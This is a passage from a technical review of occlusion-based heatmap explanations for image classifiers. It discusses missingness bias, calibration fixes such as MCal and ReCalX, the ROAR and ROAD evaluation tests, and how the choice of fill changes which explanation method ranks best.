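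Layer masking also improved LIME. After greying out the 20 patches with the highest LIME scores, accuracy was 0.609 for heatmaps made with grey and 0.334 for those made with layer masking (lower is better). The test used grey, which should have favoured the grey heatmaps.

### Training with missing patches

A network can also learn to handle missing patches. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle*, Covert and colleagues explain that training with masked inputs teaches a model to treat zeros as missing values instead of real ones. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with a random half of the patches removed. ResNet-50 then kept its labels much more often, and its LIME heatmaps did better than random ones. ViT-S behaved much as before, so Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers don't need retraining if researchers drop the tokens for missing patches.

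Researchers still use masked images in training. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on masked and unmasked versions of each image and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the two versions.

Covert, Kim and Lee found that transformers do need this training when many patches are missing. They tested ViT-Base on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and on X-rays of bones and joints. As they removed random patches, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs for the masked and full images, which is zero when the two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Most methods kept the divergence low when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, networks without extra training moved further from their original outputs, even when they excluded the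 missing tokens from attention. After extra training on masked images, excluding tokens and filling patches with zeros worked about equally well.

The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues counted changed labels, and a label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Occlusion heatmaps usually depend on the probability, so the KL test is more relevant here. Its result also suggests that *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes too far in claiming that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias.

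### Imitating the original classifier

If the original classifier can't handle gaps, a researcher can train a second network to imitate it on masked images. With f for the original and g for the imitator, Covert and colleagues minimise

E[KL(f(whole image) ‖ g(kept patches))]

averaged over images and random masks. They first draw the number of kept patches and then the patches themselves, so that g learns to handle gaps of every size. The best possible imitator gives

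g(kept patches) = E[f(whole image) | kept patches]

Suppose the kept patches fit two equally common images, and f gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The imitator's best output is the average, 0.6. Prediction difference analysis estimates the same average by sampling fills, but the imitator needs only one forward pass and no generated pixels. *FastSHAP* (2021) and *InstaSHAP* (2025) use similar imitators to calculate Shapley values.

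The imitator shares the main drawback of conditional sampling. A patch that can be predicted from the others gets little importance, even though no inpainter has filled it in.

Redundant evidence also remains a problem. With the specially trained ImageNet classifier, ranking patches by removing them one at a time gave a deletion score of 0.917, barely better than the 0.951 for a random ranking. RISE scored 0.860. Covert and colleagues trained another network to predict Shapley values directly, and it scored 0.691.

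### Is it still the same classifier?

A retrained network has different weights and may rely on different evidence, so its heatmap may be wrong for the original network. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original transformer and dropping the tokens for the missing patches. Layer masking also keeps the original weights, although it changes the calculations near the missing patches.

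An imitator is a better substitute for the original than a network retrained on the correct labels, because it also learns the original's mistakes. If the original mistakes huskies on snow for wolves, the imitator should too. But an imitator that matches the original's outputs may still rely on different pixels, as in the example of the two identical pixels.

Another solution is to train a classifier with masks from the start and deploy it. The explanation then applies to the deployed classifier, but this doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing classifier.

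### Correcting only the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its class scores. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of scores z with

z' = W·z + b

They choose the matrix W and the list b so that the corrected scores for a masked image reproduce the network's label for the whole image. In one of their brain scans, masking irrelevant parts changed a transformer's prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the tumour remained visible.

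Fitting this correction is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. With K classes there are K² + K numbers to fit, which is 6 for two classes and 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues therefore warn of overfitting when there are many classes. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed.

They measure missingness bias by comparing how often each label occurs for masked and whole images. If the network labels half of the whole scans "tumour" but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is

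0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19

Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often did better than retraining or masking attention, although retraining had the lowest bias on brain scans, at 0.00067. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. The bias measure alone can't establish this, because random labels in the right proportions would score a perfect 0. MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs and the quality of LIME heatmaps for brain scans, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

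ReCalX, from Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, makes a smaller correction. It divides all the class scores by one number, the temperature, which depends on how much of the image is missing. The aim is calibration, which means that predictions made with a probability of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. Decker and colleagues fit each temperature with 200 images and 10 masks per image. These are the largest calibration errors on ImageNet across the different amounts removed, before and after the correction:

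| Classifier | Black fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 → 0.013 | 0.416 → 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 → 0.010 | 0.071 → 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 → 0.008 | 0.037 → 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 → 0.030 | 0.055 → 0.010 |

Calibrating on whole images alone made the ViT worse, raising its error with the black fill to 0.306.

A temperature never changes the order of the classes. If a masked photograph scores 3 for "dog" and 5 for "jigsaw puzzle", a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.12 to 0.27, but "jigsaw puzzle" stays first. MCal can reverse the order, so it corrects more errors but departs further from the original classifier.

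ReCalX gives every masked image the same temperature when the patch size is fixed, so with two classes it can't change the ranking of regions. It matters more for LIME and Shapley values, which compare images with different amounts missing. When the image was changed slightly, LIME heatmaps for the ViT with a black fill changed by an average of 1.498 without ReCalX and 1.155 with it.

The table also shows the same problem in newer designs, including SigLIP, which matches images with text. Their errors are smaller than ResNet-50's but still large with a black fill. Fine masks may be especially disruptive. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found that random masking on a 56×56 grid sometimes lowered performance far more than masking on a 16×16 grid, possibly because the images were further from the training data. According to Sridhar and colleagues,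 researchers don't yet know how the bias depends on a network's design and the variety of its data.

### The shape of the gap

Dropping a patch hides its content, but the position encodings of the remaining tokens still show where it was. A gap in the shape of sunglasses can therefore reveal what was there, although only at the resolution of the patches.

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect in ResNet-50. They masked whole objects, then cut each mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally, which kept the area but destroyed the outline. The comparison showed that the outlines of black and grey masks revealed classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Layer masking depended least on the outline. Training with grey patches made the network more robust to grey masks, but it still used the outline of sunglasses.

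Random masks are unrelated to the class, so the shape of the gap doesn't help a network trained with them to predict the class. When a heatmap determines which patches are removed, the shape can give away the class. Covert and colleagues retrained classifiers on images masked this way, and several other methods appeared to find important patches better than their own. When they repeated the test without position codes, their method did best when few patches were removed, which suggests that the first classifiers had learned from where the gaps were.

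## Testing heatmaps by removing pixels

Researchers usually test an occlusion heatmap by occluding pixels again, so they must choose a fill for the test too. If the classifier reacts to that fill, the test result combines this reaction with the effect of losing the original pixels, as the heatmap does.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A photograph of an owl against the sky has three regions of equal size, and the classifier gives these probabilities for "owl":

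| Regions removed | Grey fill | Inpainted fill |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| sky | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| face | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| wings | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| sky and face | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| face and wings | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

A heatmap made with grey patches ranks the regions sky, face, wings, while one made with inpainting ranks them face, wings, sky. A lower area is better in the deletion test. If the test replaces pixels with grey, the grey heatmap scores better, with an area of 0.25 against 0.32. If it uses inpainting, the inpainted heatmap scores better, with 0.28 against 0.55. Each heatmap does best when the test replaces pixels by the same method used to make the heatmap.

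Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, report a comparison of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers. Integrated Gradients ranked best when they removed the most important pixels first and filled the gaps with pieces of training images. It ranked worst when they filled the gaps with a diffusion model instead, and also when they kept the original fill but removed the least important pixels first.

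*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the missing pixels and the unnatural look of the altered images both contribute to the usual curves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used simple inpainting to avoid visible artifacts. When pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, the output still fell fastest at first and then levelled off, which the review connects with adversarial examples. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

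### ROAR: train again after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two effects by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
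4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better heatmap.

The new network has learned that the average colour carries no information, so a drop in accuracy should come from the missing content. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, an ImageNet classifier was 0.5% accurate without retraining and 63.53% accurate with it. Accuracy on intact images was 76.68%.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, or 75% of the total.

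They then tested 18 methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on two smaller collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). Including a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, after they removed the top 90% of pixels (lower is better):

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
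|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that blocks negative values during the backward pass) all did worse than random rankings, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better at 10% removal on all three datasets. This exception appears in the figures of Hooker and colleagues, although they write that all three methods did worse than random at every fraction removed.

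SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values of 15 heatmaps, each made from a noisy copy of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the values. Both did far better than random. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did not. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, compared with 66.65% for intact images.

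Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, but two later papers included it in similar tests. In *GANMEX* (2020), which compares classes in pairs, occlusion with a GAN-generated fill did best overall. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's method on CIFAR-10. Smoothing that method's heatmaps removed the difference, so part of their advantage may have come from smoothness alone.

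Retraining also changes what the test measures. If the original network identifies huskies by their faces and a heatmap correctly marks the faces, a network retrained with the faces removed can learn to use the ears or the snow. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct heatmap gets a poor score. *GANMEX* similarly describes ROAR as testing which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, so they test removing several fractions of the pixels, hoping to see a sudden drop at that point.

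### A random rectangle beats random pixels

ROAR's random ranking scatters the removed pixels over the whole image. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared it with a single random rectangle of the same area on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They presented the current version of the paper at a workshop in 2026. These are the accuracies after retraining:

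| Share removed | Random pixels (%) | Random rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle is far better by ROAR's standard, even though neither mask depends on the classifier. Removing scattered pixels leaves the whole bird visible at a lower resolution, while a large rectangle hides most of it. A random rectangle would therefore be a tougher control than random pixels. Hiding one large area might also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

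Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps slightly before running the test. Blurring uses neither the classifier nor the image, so it can't add information about how the classifier works. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal rates. Taking the maximum over neighbouring values improved the score in 74. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

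They also constructed a case in which a heatmap gets a perfect ROAR score despite containing no information about the model. Each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of pixel 1. Some models use pixel 2, so a correct heatmap marks pixel 2 for those models, but removing it leaves the label readable from pixel 1. A heatmap that always marks pixel 1, whichever pixel the model uses, gets the perfect score.

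The blurring experiment is less conclusive than the rectangle example. Blurring adds no information, but it could still make a noisy heatmap more accurate, just as averaging several readings from a noisy thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature. This objection doesn't apply to the rectangle, which is not an estimate of anything. Together, the results suggest that ROAR favours compact, smooth heatmaps, which would help occlusion methods with large patches or soft masks whether or not their heatmaps are accurate.

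### ROAD: hide the outline of the mask

As with the sunglasses, the shape of a gap can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much this affects ROAR by training a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it identified the class almost 80% of the time with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

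This leak can give a good heatmap a low score. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and the heatmap always marks the object. Removing the object leaves a grey patch on the same side, so a retrained network can still answer correctly from the patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the heatmap gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x', they split the information that determines ROAR's result:

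I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class. The first term on the right is the information the pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. With a flat grey fill, anyone can work out the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

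The solution is a fill that makes the mask hard to detect. Rong and colleagues give each missing pixel a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If a missing pixel's direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and its diagonal neighbours 90, its filled-in brightness is two thirds of 120 plus one third of 90, or 110. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the computer solves their equations together. Adding a little random noise then prevents a network from recognising the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

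To see whether the new fill makes the test more consistent, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Weighted average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
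| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the fixed colour, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image was the worst of the four plotted variants in one removal order and the best in the other. It was the best in both orders with the new fill.

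The last two rows suggest that retraining is no longer necessary, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the result ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Without retraining, the test also runs on the network that the heatmap is supposed to explain, which I think is a bigger advantage than the speed.

However, agreement between two removal orders doesn't prove that either ranking is right. Like ROAR, ROAD also gives better scores to smooth heatmaps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. A weighted average suits small gaps but can only fill a large one with smooth colour, so a mask that removes a whole object probably remains visible.

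### Forty ways to remove pixels

Blücher and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the setup alone. They combined five fills, four superpixel sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 setups, and used each to rank the same heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The fills were the average colour, pieces of training images, a colour from the same photograph, and the outputs of a diffusion model and a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels.

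Across the 40 setups, removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Anyone who wants to promote a method can therefore look for a setup in which it ranks first.

To compare the setups, they removed superpixels at random and measured R, the area under the probability curve for the original class. A high R means that the fill disrupts the classifier little. The diffusion model gave the highest values. Pieces of training images gave low values because they don't match the rest of the picture, even though each piece is natural. The choice of fill affected R most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the superpixels' shape.

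R also limits what each test can show. If R is 0.2, random removal already destroys the prediction quickly, and removing the most important regions first can lower the area by at most 0.2. Removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. Blücher and colleagues therefore use both orders and subtract:

score = (area with the least important removed first) − (area with the most important removed first)

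R cancels out, a random heatmap scores 0, and the theoretical maximum is 1. Pihlgren and Främling used the same difference in their experiments on RISE. With this score, the 40 setups gave only seven different rankings, which differed mostly in how they ordered the weaker methods. The standard deviation of LRP's score across the setups was about 0.02, compared with more than 0.10 with either order alone.

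They also measured the circularity directly. With 25 superpixels and the simple inpainting algorithm as the test's fill, the scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one superpixel at a time, same fill as the test | 0.33 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |

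Matching the fill improves the result by 0.07 here, more than the 0.05 by which the mismatched Shapley values lead LRP. Blücher and colleagues say that a matching fill gives the best results, which held for three of their four test fills. With the fourth, a colour from the photograph, Shapley values made with training patches were ahead by 0.0015. The researchers find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values beat the other methods.

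That comparison still favours occlusion in another way. Blücher and colleagues calculated the Shapley values for the same 25 superpixels that the test removed, even when the test used a different fill. LRP gives values for individual pixels, so they had to average these within each superpixel.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

If the fill is the same, revealing pixels from most to least important produces the same images as removing the least important pixels first, but in reverse order. The insertion and deletion metrics are therefore the two halves of the combined score, and a heatmap can do well on one and badly on the other.

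Suppose an image has six equal regions: a dog's head, its body and four pieces of background. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the head and body are both visible, 0.6 for the head alone, 0.1 for the body alone and 0 for neither. A sharp heatmap marks only the head and happens to rank the body last. A spread-out heatmap peaks in the middle of the dog and ranks the body first, then the head.

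| Heatmap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.158 | 0.575 |
| Spread-out | 0.175 | 0.692 |

The sharp heatmap scores better on deletion because removing the dog's head immediately causes most of the drop in the class probability, while the spread-out one does better on insertion because adding pixels in its order soon restores the whole dog.

Novello and colleagues suggested this as the reason that RISE scored better on insertion than HSIC, whose maps look sharper. On deletion, HSIC did better than RISE on all four of their networks. A method can rank very differently on the two tests. On EfficientNet, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the 12 methods and variants, at 0.078, but came seventh on insertion, at 0.248 against 0.439 for RISE.

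The ranking can change with the measure, however. When Novello and colleagues explained the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC did worse than D-RISE on deletion (0.088 against 0.074) but better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634). Subtracting deletion from insertion would put RISE ahead of HSIC on all four classifiers (0.440 against 0.376 on ResNet-50, for example). A paper that reports only one of the two measures can therefore make either method look better, depending on which it reports.

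### Two error rates for FIDO

Measures based on labelled boxes avoid the choice of fill, but their results can differ widely between papers. FIDO with the GAN fill has a localization error of 57.0% in Chang and colleagues' paper and 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points for Chang and colleagues' 50,000 images and 1.0 for Agarwal and Nguyen's 2,000.

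Much of the difference probably comes from the images. A box around the whole image succeeds only if the labelled object's box covers at least half the image. It fails 59.7% of the time in the first set and 39.7% in the second, so about 40% of the images in the first set and 60% in the second have objects that large. Agarwal and Nguyen also kept only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

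The share of large objects can't explain the whole difference in error. Even if FIDO always succeeded on large objects and always failed on small ones, increasing the share of large objects by 20 points would lower the error by only 20 points, but the actual difference is 29.1 points. This assumes that large objects are equally easy in both sets and small ones equally hard. By comparison, the error of Fong and Vedaldi's learned blur mask fell by about 14 points, from between 43.1% and 44.0% in their own test to 29.35% in Agarwal and Nguyen's.

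The threshold may account for some of the rest. Chang and colleagues did not tune it for FIDO, and a lower one would have enlarged the boxes. In their ablation study, changing the threshold shifted the older continuous mask's error by more than 20 points, so the threshold can matter as much as the images do.

Each of the two results can be compared with those of other methods in the same table, subject to how the researchers chose the thresholds. The difference between the two results doesn't show that either paper made a mistake or that FIDO improved. Comparing the 27.9% with the 36.7% that Dabkowski and Gal reported for their masking network on ResNet-50 doesn't show that FIDO locates objects better. Running both methods on the same images, with thresholds chosen in the same way, would show which one locates objects better.

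### Planted evidence and synthetic birds

A more direct test uses a classifier whose decisions depend on a known feature. For instance, a researcher could add a watermark to every training photograph of one class, then stamp it on photographs of other classes after training. If the predictions change to the marked class, the classifier relies on the watermark, and a good heatmap should highlight it. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues did this by adding coloured dots to fire hydrants.

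The check on the predictions is essential because a network may ignore a planted feature. Among the four lesions that Uzunova copied into healthy brain scans, there was one that no method reliably located. The network may have ignored that lesion, so this can't count as a failure of the heatmaps.

Planted marks are also easier to find than ordinary evidence, since they are compact and usually sufficient by themselves. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made synthetic images of birds from which they can remove individual parts. Removing the beak, for example, leaves a beakless bird instead of one with a grey patch on its face. The change in the classifier's output then measures the beak's importance, which a heatmap should match.

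Synthetic images solve the fill problem but not the problem of redundant evidence, so a test would also have to remove several parts together. A method that works on artificial birds may not work as well on photographs, where the evidence is less clearly divided into parts.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures of heatmap quality on satellite and aerial scenes, using five heatmap methods that included occlusion and LIME. They warn that measures developed for everyday photographs may not suit such images. Localization is an example, since a label such as "forest" can apply to the whole picture and leave no object to put a box around.

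### Do heatmaps help people?

None of these measures tests whether a heatmap is useful to the person reading it. Bodria and colleagues distinguish formal measures from two kinds of test with people. In one, experts use the explanations in their real work, for example when doctors judge a diagnostic system. In the other, people without special training do a simplified task.

The LIME experiment with wolves and huskies is of the simplified kind. It is good evidence that a heatmap can help people notice a flaw, even when superpixels are replaced with plain grey. But the snow was a large, obvious cue, and the experiment tested only LIME, so it can't show whether a better fill would have helped people more.

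Comparing heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists is a different test, of whether the classifier and the radiologist use the same part of the image. An accurate heatmap may be most useful when it shows that the classifier relies on something else, as one of Uzunova's apparently did on background noise.
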